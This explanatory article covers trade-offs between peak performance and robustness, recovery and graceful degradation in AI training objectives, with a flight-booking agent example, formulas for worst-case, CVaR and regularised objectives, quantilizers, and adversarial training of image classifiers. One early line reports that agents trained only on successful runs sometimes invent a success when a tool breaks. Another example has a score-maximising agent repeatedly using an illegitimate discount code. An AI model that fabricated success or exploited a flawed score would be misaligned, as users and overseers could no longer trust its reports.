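# Trade-offs between output performance and robustness or recovery in AI training objectives

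## Peak performance, robustness, recovery and graceful degradation as training goals

Training an AI system means adjusting the internal numbers of a model until a chosen score improves. The rule for computing that score is the training objective. In deep learning, the method behind nearly all current systems, these numbers are called weights, and they set the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The model produces an output, the training software scores it, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After a very large number of steps, the model does well on what the objective measures, over the examples the developers supplied. It may also develop other useful properties, but the procedure does not optimize for them.

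A system can therefore be excellent at booking flights but unable to cope when the search service goes down. Developers can train for both abilities, but it is less clear whether doing so means giving up some booking performance, and if so, why.

### How models learn, and from what

Developers train a language model on several objectives in turn. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next word in a huge body of text from the words before it. Its score rises with the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Developers then fine-tune the model to imitate demonstrations, such as questions paired with good answers, or full records of a task that a person or another model carried out well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a cheap and popular variant called distillation, in which a "student" model imitates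 the outputs of a more powerful "teacher".

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for each, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from human ratings. For mathematics and code, it often comes from a program that marks the answer right or wrong, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The finished model becomes an agent when developers wrap it in software that lets it call tools, read the results and choose a next step. Researchers call an agent's rule for choosing its next action its policy, and use the same word for the neural networks that control robots or play games.

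All these objectives are normally averages over words, demonstrations, or attempts. Averages are convenient because a developer can estimate them from a random sample, and raising them usually helps most users. But an average weights each situation by how often it comes up in training. If a search tool times out in one training run out of a thousand, an agent that fails every one of those runs lowers its average success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. If the tool never times out in training, being unable to handle timeouts doesn't lower the agent's average.

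Tools seldom fail during training. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for teaching agents to handle tool failures, observes that the usual training pipelines optimise only for successful runs, and that the resulting agents stall or invent a success when a tool breaks. *ReGRPO* (2026) notes that demonstrations, too, rarely include a recovery step. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning on final results gives two runs with the same result the same reward, even if one contained many more failed calls.

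Developers have a practical reason to keep faults out of training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use tools that failed at random, then tested it with working tools. When up to 5% of calls failed in training, test scores hardly changed. At high failure rates, learning became slower and less stable because the model completed too few tasks to earn informative rewards. Since the test contained no faults, the experiment measured how training with faults affected normal performance, but not whether it helped the model handle faults.

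### One booking, three faults

A user might ask an agent to buy the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 14 May, for no more than €200. The agent calls a search tool, compares fares and pays. Its clean performance, which control engineers call nominal performance, is the share of such requests it completes correctly when every tool works. Peak performance is the highest clean performance that training can reach.

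The search tool may time out, return a price that is an hour out of date, or stop working permanently because its provider has withdrawn it.

The timeout is the mildest of these, since the agent gets an error message and a second call will often succeed, but it still causes trouble in deployed systems. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which tests tool-using agents under 22 kinds of disturbance, cites a bug report about LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. According to the report, requests had no time limit under LangChain's default settings, so a slow tool could hang an agent indefinitely.

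The stale price is more dangerous because nothing signals the error. The agent pays €240 for a seat listed at €180, and the log shows a normal run. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the rules that financial regulators apply to technology breakdowns, calls this silent degradation. The service stays up but gives wrong answers, so it doesn't breach a rule that counts only hours of downtime.

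Retrying is useless once the tool has been withdrawn. The agent can switch to another search service if it has one. Otherwise, the best it can do is stop before paying and say so.

Robustness means keeping the score close to clean performance when inputs, surroundings or tools change. If an agent completes 90 of 100 bookings with a working tool and 70 with an unreliable one, its robustness gap is 20 percentage points. Recovery means returning to a course that completes the task after a fault or mistake, for instance by noticing an overcharge, cancelling within the free period and searching again. Graceful degradation means losing performance in proportion to the disturbance, and stopping or reporting failure when the task cannot be done. If one airline is missing from the results, an agent that degrades gracefully books the best remaining fare and mentions the omission. Resilience is the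 general term for all three.

Robustness and recovery overlap. An agent that retries after a timeout and then books the right flight has recovered within that run, and over a hundred such runs its retries keep the robustness gap small. Researchers separate the two differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes retries and fallbacks as "fault robustness", though they could equally count as recovery.

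A robustness goal has to specify the type of disturbance, because some types reduce performance much more than others. Across 21 models, Zhou and colleagues found that noisy wording, such as typos in the user's request, lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while temporary tool errors lowered it by roughly 30% and misleading tool descriptions by roughly 40%.

### Having one property without the others

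An agent can perform well on clean runs but recover poorly from failures. Vuddanti and colleagues tested a comparison agent, built on Gemma-3-12B, that had learned only from successful runs. It completed 57% of the tasks in a test that mixed clean and faulty runs, but recovered from only 33% of the failures it met. The tools were simulated and a language model did the grading, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the gap between them is large.

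A policy can also be robust without recovering well, or the reverse. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on teams of cooperating agents that controlled robot hands, drones, traffic lights and the voltage of a power network. They measured robustness by leaving a disturbance on while the team worked. They measured recovery, which they call resilience, by starting the team in a disturbed state and then applying no further disturbance. Some policies coped with constant noise but failed when they started from an unusual state, often because their training had included few such states. Others recovered well from bad starting points but did poorly under persistent noise, which repeatedly caused them to take slightly wrong actions.

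The booking agent could show either pattern. If it queries three search services every time, a timeout at one of them will barely affect it. But if it books the wrong date, it may then reserve a hotel for that date, because no training run began with a mistaken booking. An agent with the opposite pattern mishandles half its timeouts but checks each confirmation against the request and undoes any booking that doesn't match. An agent that declines every request fails safely in a sense, since it never pays a wrong fare, but it is useless.

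Recovery can be erratic. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes an episode in which an agent managing congestion on a power grid took about 20 steps to return to normal after a large disturbance and about 200 after a smaller one.

The properties are still related. Li and colleagues found that tuning a team for better clean performance also improved its robustness and recovery under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances grew. Clean performance is therefore a usable proxy for resilience when disturbances are mild, but a poor one when they are severe and the information would matter more.

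### Where the distinctions come from

Most of these distinctions are older than language models. The standard vocabulary of dependable computing comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the service that users receive deviates from correct service. One component's failure is a fault for the next component. A slow search tool has a timing failure, a tool that returns stale prices has a content failure, and a withdrawn tool has a halt failure. Each is an external fault for the agent. The stale €180 price in the agent's working notes is then an error. It becomes a failure only if the agent pays, so it can still be corrected before then.

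The taxonomy's methods for correcting an error include rollback and rollforward. In rollback, the system returns to an earlier sound state, as when the agent discards its search results and starts again from the user's request. In rollforward, it moves to a new state from which work can continue, for example by keeping an odd booking and rearranging the rest of the trip around it. Avizienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, and they describe degraded modes that range from slow or limited service to safe shutdown. A separate framework by Shelton, Koopman and Nace, summarised in *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026), treats graceful degradation as shedding non-critical functions to protect critical ones. For example, the booking agent might give up seat selection but keep the €200 limit.

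Resilience engineering grew out of the study of accidents and of settings, such as hospitals, where people have to deal with surprises. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) calls a system resilient if it can adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required. Woods (2015) sorted the meanings of resilience into four: rebound after a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds what the system was built for, and the capacity to keep adapting over the long run. Woods focuses on the third, graceful extensibility. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes its opposite, brittleness, as a sudden collapse of performance once events push a system past its boundary. Graceful extensibility is more demanding than graceful degradation because the system has to find new resources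 and new ways of working at the edge of its range.

Researchers have begun to apply these concepts to AI testing. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) adapts Woods's categories to agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. Two of the methods it compares, Reflexion and CoPAL, look almost equal by success rate, at 56.3% and 55.8%, but one needed 4.8 times as much extra work as the other to get back on course after a disruption.

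*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) reviews how industrial reliability methods carry over to AI. It divides reliability into six dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability. Robustness includes graceful degradation, which is whether a system declines smoothly or collapses. Recoverability is a separate dimension and covers whether anyone can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. The review treats the mean task success rate as the least informative form of evidence because it doesn't show how a result came about or how bad the failures were.

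The review also counts abstaining, or passing the matter to a person, as reliable behaviour when a system finds its reasoning incomplete or unsupported. By that standard, an agent that reports the search tool missing and stops has behaved reliably. Under a reward that recognises only completed bookings, it scores zero, the same as an agent that invented a confirmation number. Pan and colleagues caution that most studies of agent faults so far rely on simulated tasks or on faults that the researchers made up, and that field data have yet to confirm their findings.

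### Three explanations of a trade-off

Suppose developers retrain the booking agent to cope with faults, and its clean performance drops from 90% to 86%. The drop could have any of three explanations, each with a different remedy.

- **Forced trade-off.** The problem itself rules out the best of both properties, for any model of any size. If a fare sells out in seconds and checking it takes a minute, every agent must either buy unchecked and sometimes overpay, or check and sometimes lose the seat.
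- **Resource trade-off.** Both properties are available, at the price of more data, computation or model capacity. Vuddanti and colleagues raised the recovery rate of the model Llama-3.1-8B from 22% to 80% with a method that drew on more than 50,000 training records containing recoveries, and the average completed task then took about 3.1 steps where it had taken 2.3.
- **Unrewarded property.** The property is missing because the objective never asked for it, and it conflicts with nothing. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a model's clean training examples with about the same number of disturbed ones, the model coped better with faults, and its clean accuracy was 64.3% against 63.8% for the ordinary version.

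Neither experimental result is conclusive. In the first, the extra steps did not appear on every model, and on Qwen-2.5-14B the average number of steps fell slightly in the same test. In the second, the clean test had only 199 tasks and a margin of error of ±6.5 percentage points, so it could have missed a real drop in performance of a few points.

A fall in clean performance after one training run is consistent with all three explanations, so telling them apart takes more evidence. Showing that a trade-off is forced requires an argument that covers every possible model, which in practice means a proof. Avizienis and colleagues note that availability and safety conflict and that designers have to trade one against the other, but they base this on engineering experience, not a theorem. A resource trade-off should shrink as the budget grows. To test whether a property was unrewarded, one can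 change the objective or the training examples, hold the budget fixed, and see whether clean performance stays the same.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same system. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, a few failing tools in training barely lower the score, while many failing tools lower it considerably. If longer training recovered the lost score, this would be a resource trade-off. If no amount of training recovered it, a forced trade-off would be more plausible, though it would still need a proof.

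## Average-case, worst-case and risk-averse objectives

Whether a loss of clean performance is worthwhile depends on how the results of many runs are combined into one score. Suppose the developers of the booking agent have trained two versions. Policy A scores 100 when the tools work and 20 under a fault, while Policy B scores 92 and 70. Faults occur in 5% of runs and, for simplicity, each policy earns the same score on every run under the same condition.

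### Five formulas and the policies they select

Write π for a policy, c for a condition (working tools or a fault), p(c) for the share of runs in which that condition occurs, and R(π, c) for the policy's score under it. The usual objective is the expected return, or mean:

Mean(π) = Σ p(c) × R(π, c)

Σ adds up the terms for all conditions. Policy A has the higher mean, with 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96 against 90.9 for B. B overtakes A only when faults occur in more than about 13.8% of runs, the rate at which its 50-point lead under a fault offsets its 8-point deficit in other runs. A property goes unrewarded when the formula has no term for it. If training included no faults, for example, a policy that scored 100 without a fault and 70 with one would only tie with A.

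The worst-case objective, also called max-min, keeps only the lowest score:

Worst(π) = min over c in C of R(π, c)

Here C is the uncertainty set, the list of conditions the developers want to cover. A's worst-case score is 20 and B's is 70, so max-min selects B, even though B scores 8 points lower than A on clean performance and 5.1 points lower on the mean. The formula doesn't include the probabilities p(c), so max-min would still select B if faults occurred in only one run in a million.

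Max-min also counts only a policy's lowest score. A policy that scored 70 in all conditions would tie with B, although B scores 22 points higher with working tools. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to worst-case planning, explains that in general no other policy can beat a max-min solution in every condition at once, but some max-min solutions can be improved in one condition without doing worse in the others. At least one max-min solution can't be improved this way. So when a model trained on the worst case loses clean performance, part of that loss may have done nothing to improve its worst case.

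Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these two objectives. It is the mean of the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR(π) = (1/α) × ∫ F⁻¹(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to α

F⁻¹(τ) is the score below which a fraction τ of runs fall, and the integral averages those scores. At α = 100% the formula gives the ordinary mean, and at 5% or below it gives the worst case. At α = 10%, half of the worst 10% of runs are faulted and half are normal, so A scores 60 and B scores 81. B scores higher than A for any α under about 36%.

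As long as α exceeds the fault rate, CVaR equals a mean in which faults are 1/α times as common. At α = 10%, a 5% fault rate counts as 50%. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that, more generally, optimising CVaR is equivalent to planning against an imaginary adversary who can reweight the probabilities of what happens next. α limits how much the adversary can increase any probability.

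Developers can also set the exchange rate by hand with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

Sum(π) = (1 − λ) × R(π, clean) + λ × R(π, fault)

Some methods for training image classifiers use an objective of this form, with the loss on deliberately altered images as the second term. The calculation is the same as for the mean, with λ in place of the fault rate, so B is better under this objective once λ exceeds 0.138.

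A weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose a third policy, E, scores 95 and 45. At low values of λ it loses to A, at high values it loses to B, and no value in between makes it the winner. A floor on the worst case can select it:

maximise Mean(π) subject to Worst(π) ≥ f

With the floor f at 45, A fails to meet it, and E has a higher mean than B (92.5 against 90.9). Tossing a coin before each run to choose between A and B raises the mean to 93.45 and gives an average of exactly 45 under a fault. But half of the faulted runs would score 20, so the coin toss is acceptable only if the floor is meant to hold on average. In a small example from Rawat, about when to replace an engine under a limit on replacements, the best policy without randomising returned 3.45 and the best policy with randomising returned 4.67.

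Between A and B, raising the floor (the guaranteed score under a fault) by one point lowers the mean by about 0.1 points. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the constraint, and some training methods in control find the matching λ automatically.

| Objective | A | B | Selected | What the choice gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 5% faults | 96 | 90.9 | A | 50 points whenever a fault occurs |
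| Worst case | 20 | 70 | B | 5.1 points of the mean |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 60 | 81 | B | 5.1 points of the mean |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | 60 | 81 | B | 5.1 points of the mean |
| Mean with a floor of 45 | excluded | 90.9 | B | 5.1 points of the mean |

The table assumes that A and B are the best policies available. In practice, training often produces policies well short of the best, and changing the objective may then not lower average performance. Rawat trained a network to manage stock under occasional surges in demand, then had it choose orders either by the mean of all predicted outcomes or by the mean of the worst 5%. The risk-averse version did slightly better in its worst 5% of runs (−55.3 against −57.5) and no worse on average (36.4 against 34.9, a difference within the noise). An exact solution of the same problem beat both versions on both measures (−51.5 and 40.4), so the network's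 shortcomings affected the results more than any conflict between the two goals.

### The price of robustness

Computing an average requires probabilities, so stochastic optimisation starts by assuming that the uncertainty has a probabilistic description (Bertsimas, 2011). Robust optimisation replaces the probabilities with a set of possible values and protects against the worst of them. Its earliest form assumed that every uncertain number would take its worst value at the same time, which could sacrifice a lot of performance.

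*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) made the degree of protection adjustable. Its method sets a budget, Γ, for how many uncertain values can turn out badly at the same time. Setting Γ to 0 gives no protection, and setting it to the total number of uncertain values gives full protection. The price of robustness is how much the objective worsens as Γ rises.

Suppose the booking agent reserves 100 hotel rooms, each of which may cost up to €10 more or less than quoted. To cover the maximum rise on all 100, it must hold back €1,000. With Γ = 30, it holds back €300. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, the chance of exceeding the reserve is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), or about 1.1% here. The smaller reserve is nearly always enough because independent errors mostly cancel out.

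That whole calculation assumes independence. If all the rooms are in one hotel and the hotel raises its rates, the €300 is used up at once and the agent is still €700 short. Tool faults can be independent or correlated. Random timeouts at separate services are close to independent, so it is sensible to train for a budget of one or two failures per run. But a network outage takes down every tool together, and such a budget would badly underestimate the number of failures.

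### When ordinary training is robust enough

Small disturbances may need no special training at all. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proved a bound to this effect in August 2026. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of the next state. Yang and colleagues consider agents that run indefinitely, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and measure the long-run average reward ρ. Their bound is

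ρ* − σH₀ ≤ ρ(π, σ) ≤ ρ*(σ) ≤ ρ*

Here ρ* is the best average reward without disturbances. ρ*(σ) is the best worst-case average reward that any policy can achieve under disturbances of size σ, where σ is the most that a disturbance can shift the probability of any set of next states. ρ(π, σ) is the worst-case average reward, under the same disturbances, of a policy π that is optimal when there are none. The bias span H₀ is roughly the difference in total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst, and is at least 1 by definition.

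At each step, a disturbance can move at most a share σ of the probability from good next states to bad ones. Landing in a bad state instead of a good one reduces future reward by at most H₀, so the loss per step is at most σH₀. If landing in a bad state loses 20 steps' full reward and disturbances shift probabilities by 0.1%, the ordinary policy loses at most 0.02 of a step's full reward at each step. Developers who can tolerate that loss don't need a robust objective. The bound also links robustness to recovery, because H₀ is small when the agent can recover from a bad state with little lost reward.

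The guarantee has two restrictions. It holds for at least one optimal policy but not necessarily all of them, so when several policies tie under clean conditions, training might produce one that lacks it. Yang and colleagues also assume that the system settles into the same single group of recurring states from any starting point, under every policy and every allowed disturbance. This excludes an agent that could work normally forever but could also enter a failure it can never leave, such as the permanent loss of a search tool.

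Once σH₀ exceeds the tolerated loss ε, ordinary training may no longer suffice, and learning the robust policy takes more data. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed per state and action rises from min(H₀, H_σ)/ε² to (min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²)/ε², where H_σ is the bias span of the worst-case problem. With both spans at 20 and σ at 0.1, that is three times as many samples. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better across such problems, so the extra data is unavoidable.

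Under large disturbances, an optimal policy can lose its advantage. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) constructs a problem with just two possible worlds in which the optimal policy for one does about as badly in the other as an arbitrary policy would. This is compatible with the earlier result because σH₀ can be as large as the whole reward when the worlds differ a lot or a mistake greatly reduces the reward.

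### Regularisation as a hedge against wrong rewards

So far the score itself has been correct and the conditions uncertain. The score can also be wrong, for instance when a reward model trained on human ratings overrates some answers. A common addition to reinforcement learning turns out to protect against limited errors of this sort. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage of training:

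maximise Σ π(a) × r(a) − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a and r(a) is its reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over actions drawn from π, and it is zero when π and π₀ are the same. A smaller β means a stronger penalty. Entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for spreading probability across actions, is the special case in which π₀ gives every action the same probability.

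Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that this objective equals a max-min game. An imaginary adversary lowers the reward of each action by some amount Δr(a), or raises it if Δr(a) is negative, within the limit

Σ π₀(a) × exp(β × Δr(a)) ≤ 1

For example, suppose the reference agent uses search services X and Y equally often, the reward model rates X at 90 and Y at 68, and 1/β is 10. The best regularised policy then uses X about 90% of the time. If the ratings are right, it averages 87.8, which is 2.2 points less than always using X. In its worst allowed case, the model has overrated X by 5.9 and underrated Y by 16.1, so both services are worth 84.1 and the policy also scores 84.1. A policy that always used X could fall to about 83.1 within the same limit, so the regularised policy's guaranteed score is about one point higher.

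The protected set is determined by the penalty formula, not by the actual errors. If X has been returning stale prices and is really worth 20, the error is 70 points, far outside the limit, and the policy averages about 25. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism in general terms. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in pursuit of a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward.

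Correcting the reward is the alternative. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives a range of possible rewards for each answer, and derive a single pessimistic value from it:

r̃ = −t × log E[exp(−r/t)]

E is the average over the possible rewards, and t is the strength of the KL penalty. As t grows, the formula approaches the mean reward, and as t shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst-case reward. At a 5% fault rate, A narrowly leads B by 91.0 to 90.6 when t = 50, but B leads by 90.1 to 73.9 when t = 20.

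Regularisation can also help when the environment changes, though the guarantee is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained policies to push a puck to a goal and then put a barrier in the way. The ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The entropy-regularised policy had learned many routes, and some still worked. Their proof for changed environments requires a relatively large entropy weight and a more pessimistic reward than the one the developers care about. Computing that reward can require a good model of the environment. Eysenbach and Levine don't present the method as the best available.

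Plots in Eysenbach and Levine's paper suggested that a stronger entropy bonus might reduce robustness to reward errors. Brekelmans and colleagues disagree, and attribute this result to using raw entropy instead of a divergence from a proper reference policy. With the divergence, a stronger penalty enlarges the set of reward errors the policy is protected against, as one would expect, but lowers the guaranteed value.

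Converting a robust problem into an entropy-regularised one has been less useful than the reverse. According to *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), for any set of possible reward functions there is a single reward function on which entropy-regularised training yields a robust policy. But constructing that reward function uses the robust policy's own action probabilities, so it requires solving the robust problem first.

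### Quantilizers

A KL penalty restrains the average drift from the reference policy. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a hard cap on each action. A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution D over actions, for example the actions a competent person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q:

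P(a) = D(a)/q for actions in the top fraction q, and 0 for all others

Quantilizing makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. The expected amount of any harm that the score overlooks is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be when sampling from D, even if nobody knows what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this guarantee.

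Suppose human travel clerks use a discount code illegitimately in one in a thousand bookings, which eventually costs €10,000 each time, and the agent's score counts only the fare. The clerks' expected cost is €10 per booking. The illegitimate code gives the lowest fare, so an agent that maximises the score uses it every time and costs €10,000 per booking. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses it once in a hundred bookings, for an expected cost of €100 per booking. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is €1,000.

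In exchange, the agent takes an average action from the top tenth instead of the best one. *When to use quantilization* describes q as a parameter that covers the whole frontier between score and guaranteed cost. At q = 1 the agent imitates D, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser with no guarantee.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on D, the distribution of ordinary actions it samples from. If those actions are often very harmful, a small multiple of their expected harm is still large. D must also contain the behaviour the task requires. Demonstrations rarely include recovery steps, as *ReGRPO* noted, so a quantilizer built on them would seldom recover from a fault. Quantilizing protects against a flawed score but does little for robustness to broken tools.

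Long tasks involve repeated decisions, which MIRI lists among the cases where ordinary quantilizers do poorly. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately at q = 0.1, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 times as likely. Over 20 tool calls the factor can reach 10²⁰, which makes the bound useless unless harms add up from step to step. Quantilizing the complete plan restores the factor of 10, but then the developers need a trusted distribution over complete plans.

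### Are worst-case sets arbitrary and over-conservative?

Someone has to decide what goes into the uncertainty set, and the data may not determine the choice. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi, 2017) states the usual objection that hedging against an unlikely worst case can cause losses in every other situation. In the booking example, adding a fault to the set that no tool has ever shown could reverse the choice of policy.

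For agents that act over many steps, part of the over-caution comes from the mathematics. Rawat gives the standard robust formula for the value V(s) of being in state s:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′) × V(s′) }

P(s, a) is the set of allowed probabilities for the next state s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The minimum applies separately to every state and action, as though each tool could independently fail at the worst possible moment, which a real fault with a single cause could not make happen. This assumption, called rectangularity, makes the objective more conservative, but researchers accept it because the problem is NP-hard in general without it, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

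*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) compared two sets of allowed deviations, one in which a few shared factors drive all the deviations and one in which each state deviates independently. At the largest deviation tested, the same ordinary policy had a worst-case score of 90.04 under the first set and 85.46 under the second. Optimising for the worst case raised the second score only to 86.62 and left the first unchanged. The choice of set changed the result about four times as much as robust training did, which supports the charge of arbitrariness.

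Several responses weaken the objection without removing it. A budget such as Γ excludes the least likely combinations. Developers can also base the size of the set on evidence. Rawat describes calibrating it by detection error, which depends on how easily the available data could distinguish an alternative model from the preferred one. Models that the data would already have ruled out can be left out of the set. This works for gradual shifts, but if a tool has never failed, there is no data from which to judge how it might. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi compute each policy's worst, average and best cases instead of a single number, and keep every policy that no other beats on all three. A person can then see the trade-offs and choose among the remaining policies.

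A cautious objective can also reduce performance only slightly under expected conditions. Rawat simulated a saver who plans for one pattern of income and then meets a much poorer one. Under the expected pattern, the most robust policy tested scored −4.948 and the ordinary policy scored −4.941, a loss of about 0.1%. Under the poorer pattern, the robust policy scored −8.486 and the ordinary one −8.694. A policy designed with knowledge of the poorer pattern reached −7.606, so the robust policy closed only about a fifth of the gap, which suggests that the worst-case set was, if anything, too small.

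Using the mean also requires choosing a fault rate, because the rate in training is rarely the rate in use. Choosing between A and B only requires judging whether the rate in use is above or below 13.8%. If it is 1%, B's mean is 7.4 points lower than A's, and if it is 30%, A's mean is 9.4 points lower than B's.

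## Adversarial training of classifiers and its cost in ordinary accuracy

The effect of a worst-case objective on ordinary performance is easier to study in image classifiers than in agents, because a single number limits the disturbance and every image has a known label. An ordinarily trained classifier can fail completely when an attacker changes each pixel by an amount that people barely notice. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network labelled 93.81% of unaltered test images correctly and none of the altered ones. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy, the score on altered images, to 43.51%, but lowered clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, to 83.51%. Researchers disagree about whether that ten-point loss was avoidable.

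### The inner search and the outer update

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss L over images x with labels y. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the image and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. This is the max-min objective applied to each image separately and then averaged over images. Most work uses an ℓ∞ limit, which lets each colour value change by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker can raise or lower each colour value by up to eight levels out of 256. An ℓ2 limit restricts the total size of the change instead.

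Each training step starts with a search for the worst δ. The software adds slight random noise to an image, then calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It moves each value a small step in that direction, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats the calculation from the altered image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used ten steps of 0.007 on CIFAR-10. The outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Each training step needs a new search because the updated network has different weak points. According to Zhang and colleagues, this procedure typically makes training more than ten times slower, though later algorithms removed most of the slowdown.

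The search finds a damaging perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a stronger attack could still lower the measured robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues list five earlier CIFAR-10 defences whose robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 15% under adapted attacks. Many researchers now test with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks that need no manual tuning.

The protection also depends on the choice of Δ. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, note that training against ℓ∞ perturbations typically weakens robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, and vice versa. One version of their method trains three copies of a network, one on clean images, one on ℓ∞ perturbations and one on ℓ2 perturbations, and periodically averages their weights.

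### A problem in which every classifier pays

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no classifier can become robust without losing ordinary accuracy. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

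Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but random errors mostly cancel in the average of all 10,000. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies on the weak features.

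An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 at worst, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

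No classifier can achieve both scores. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The strong feature contradicts the label in 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those conflicts. But an attacker can create an identical-looking conflict in the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right, and the classifier will then be wrong in at least four-fifths of them. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%. More generally, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a clean error rate of δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ, so 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76% robust accuracy.

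This trade-off is forced because the bound holds for every classifier, regardless of the amount of data. Robustness is also unrewarded in this example, since nothing in the ordinary objective favours the strong feature. A classifier with 95% clean and robust accuracy exists, but Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier leads to more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy.

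With a perturbation limit of 0.01 instead of 0.06, the average of the weak features would still be right 97.7% of the time under attack, more often than the strong feature. Whether real classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness therefore depends on how large the usual limits are relative to the features that distinguish real images.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) examined 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that smaller perturbations could fool the more accurate ones. This correlation among existing networks doesn't show that a more accurate network must be less robust.

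### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of clean images the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, close enough for an attacker to change the predicted label. One CIFAR-10 network had 11.4% ordinary error and 39.5% boundary error, which add up to a robust error of 50.9%, so most of its failures under attack were on images it classified correctly without an attack.

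Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + w × max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

f(x) is the network's output on the clean image and f(x′) its output on the altered one. The first term penalises wrong labels on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. It doesn't involve the correct label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

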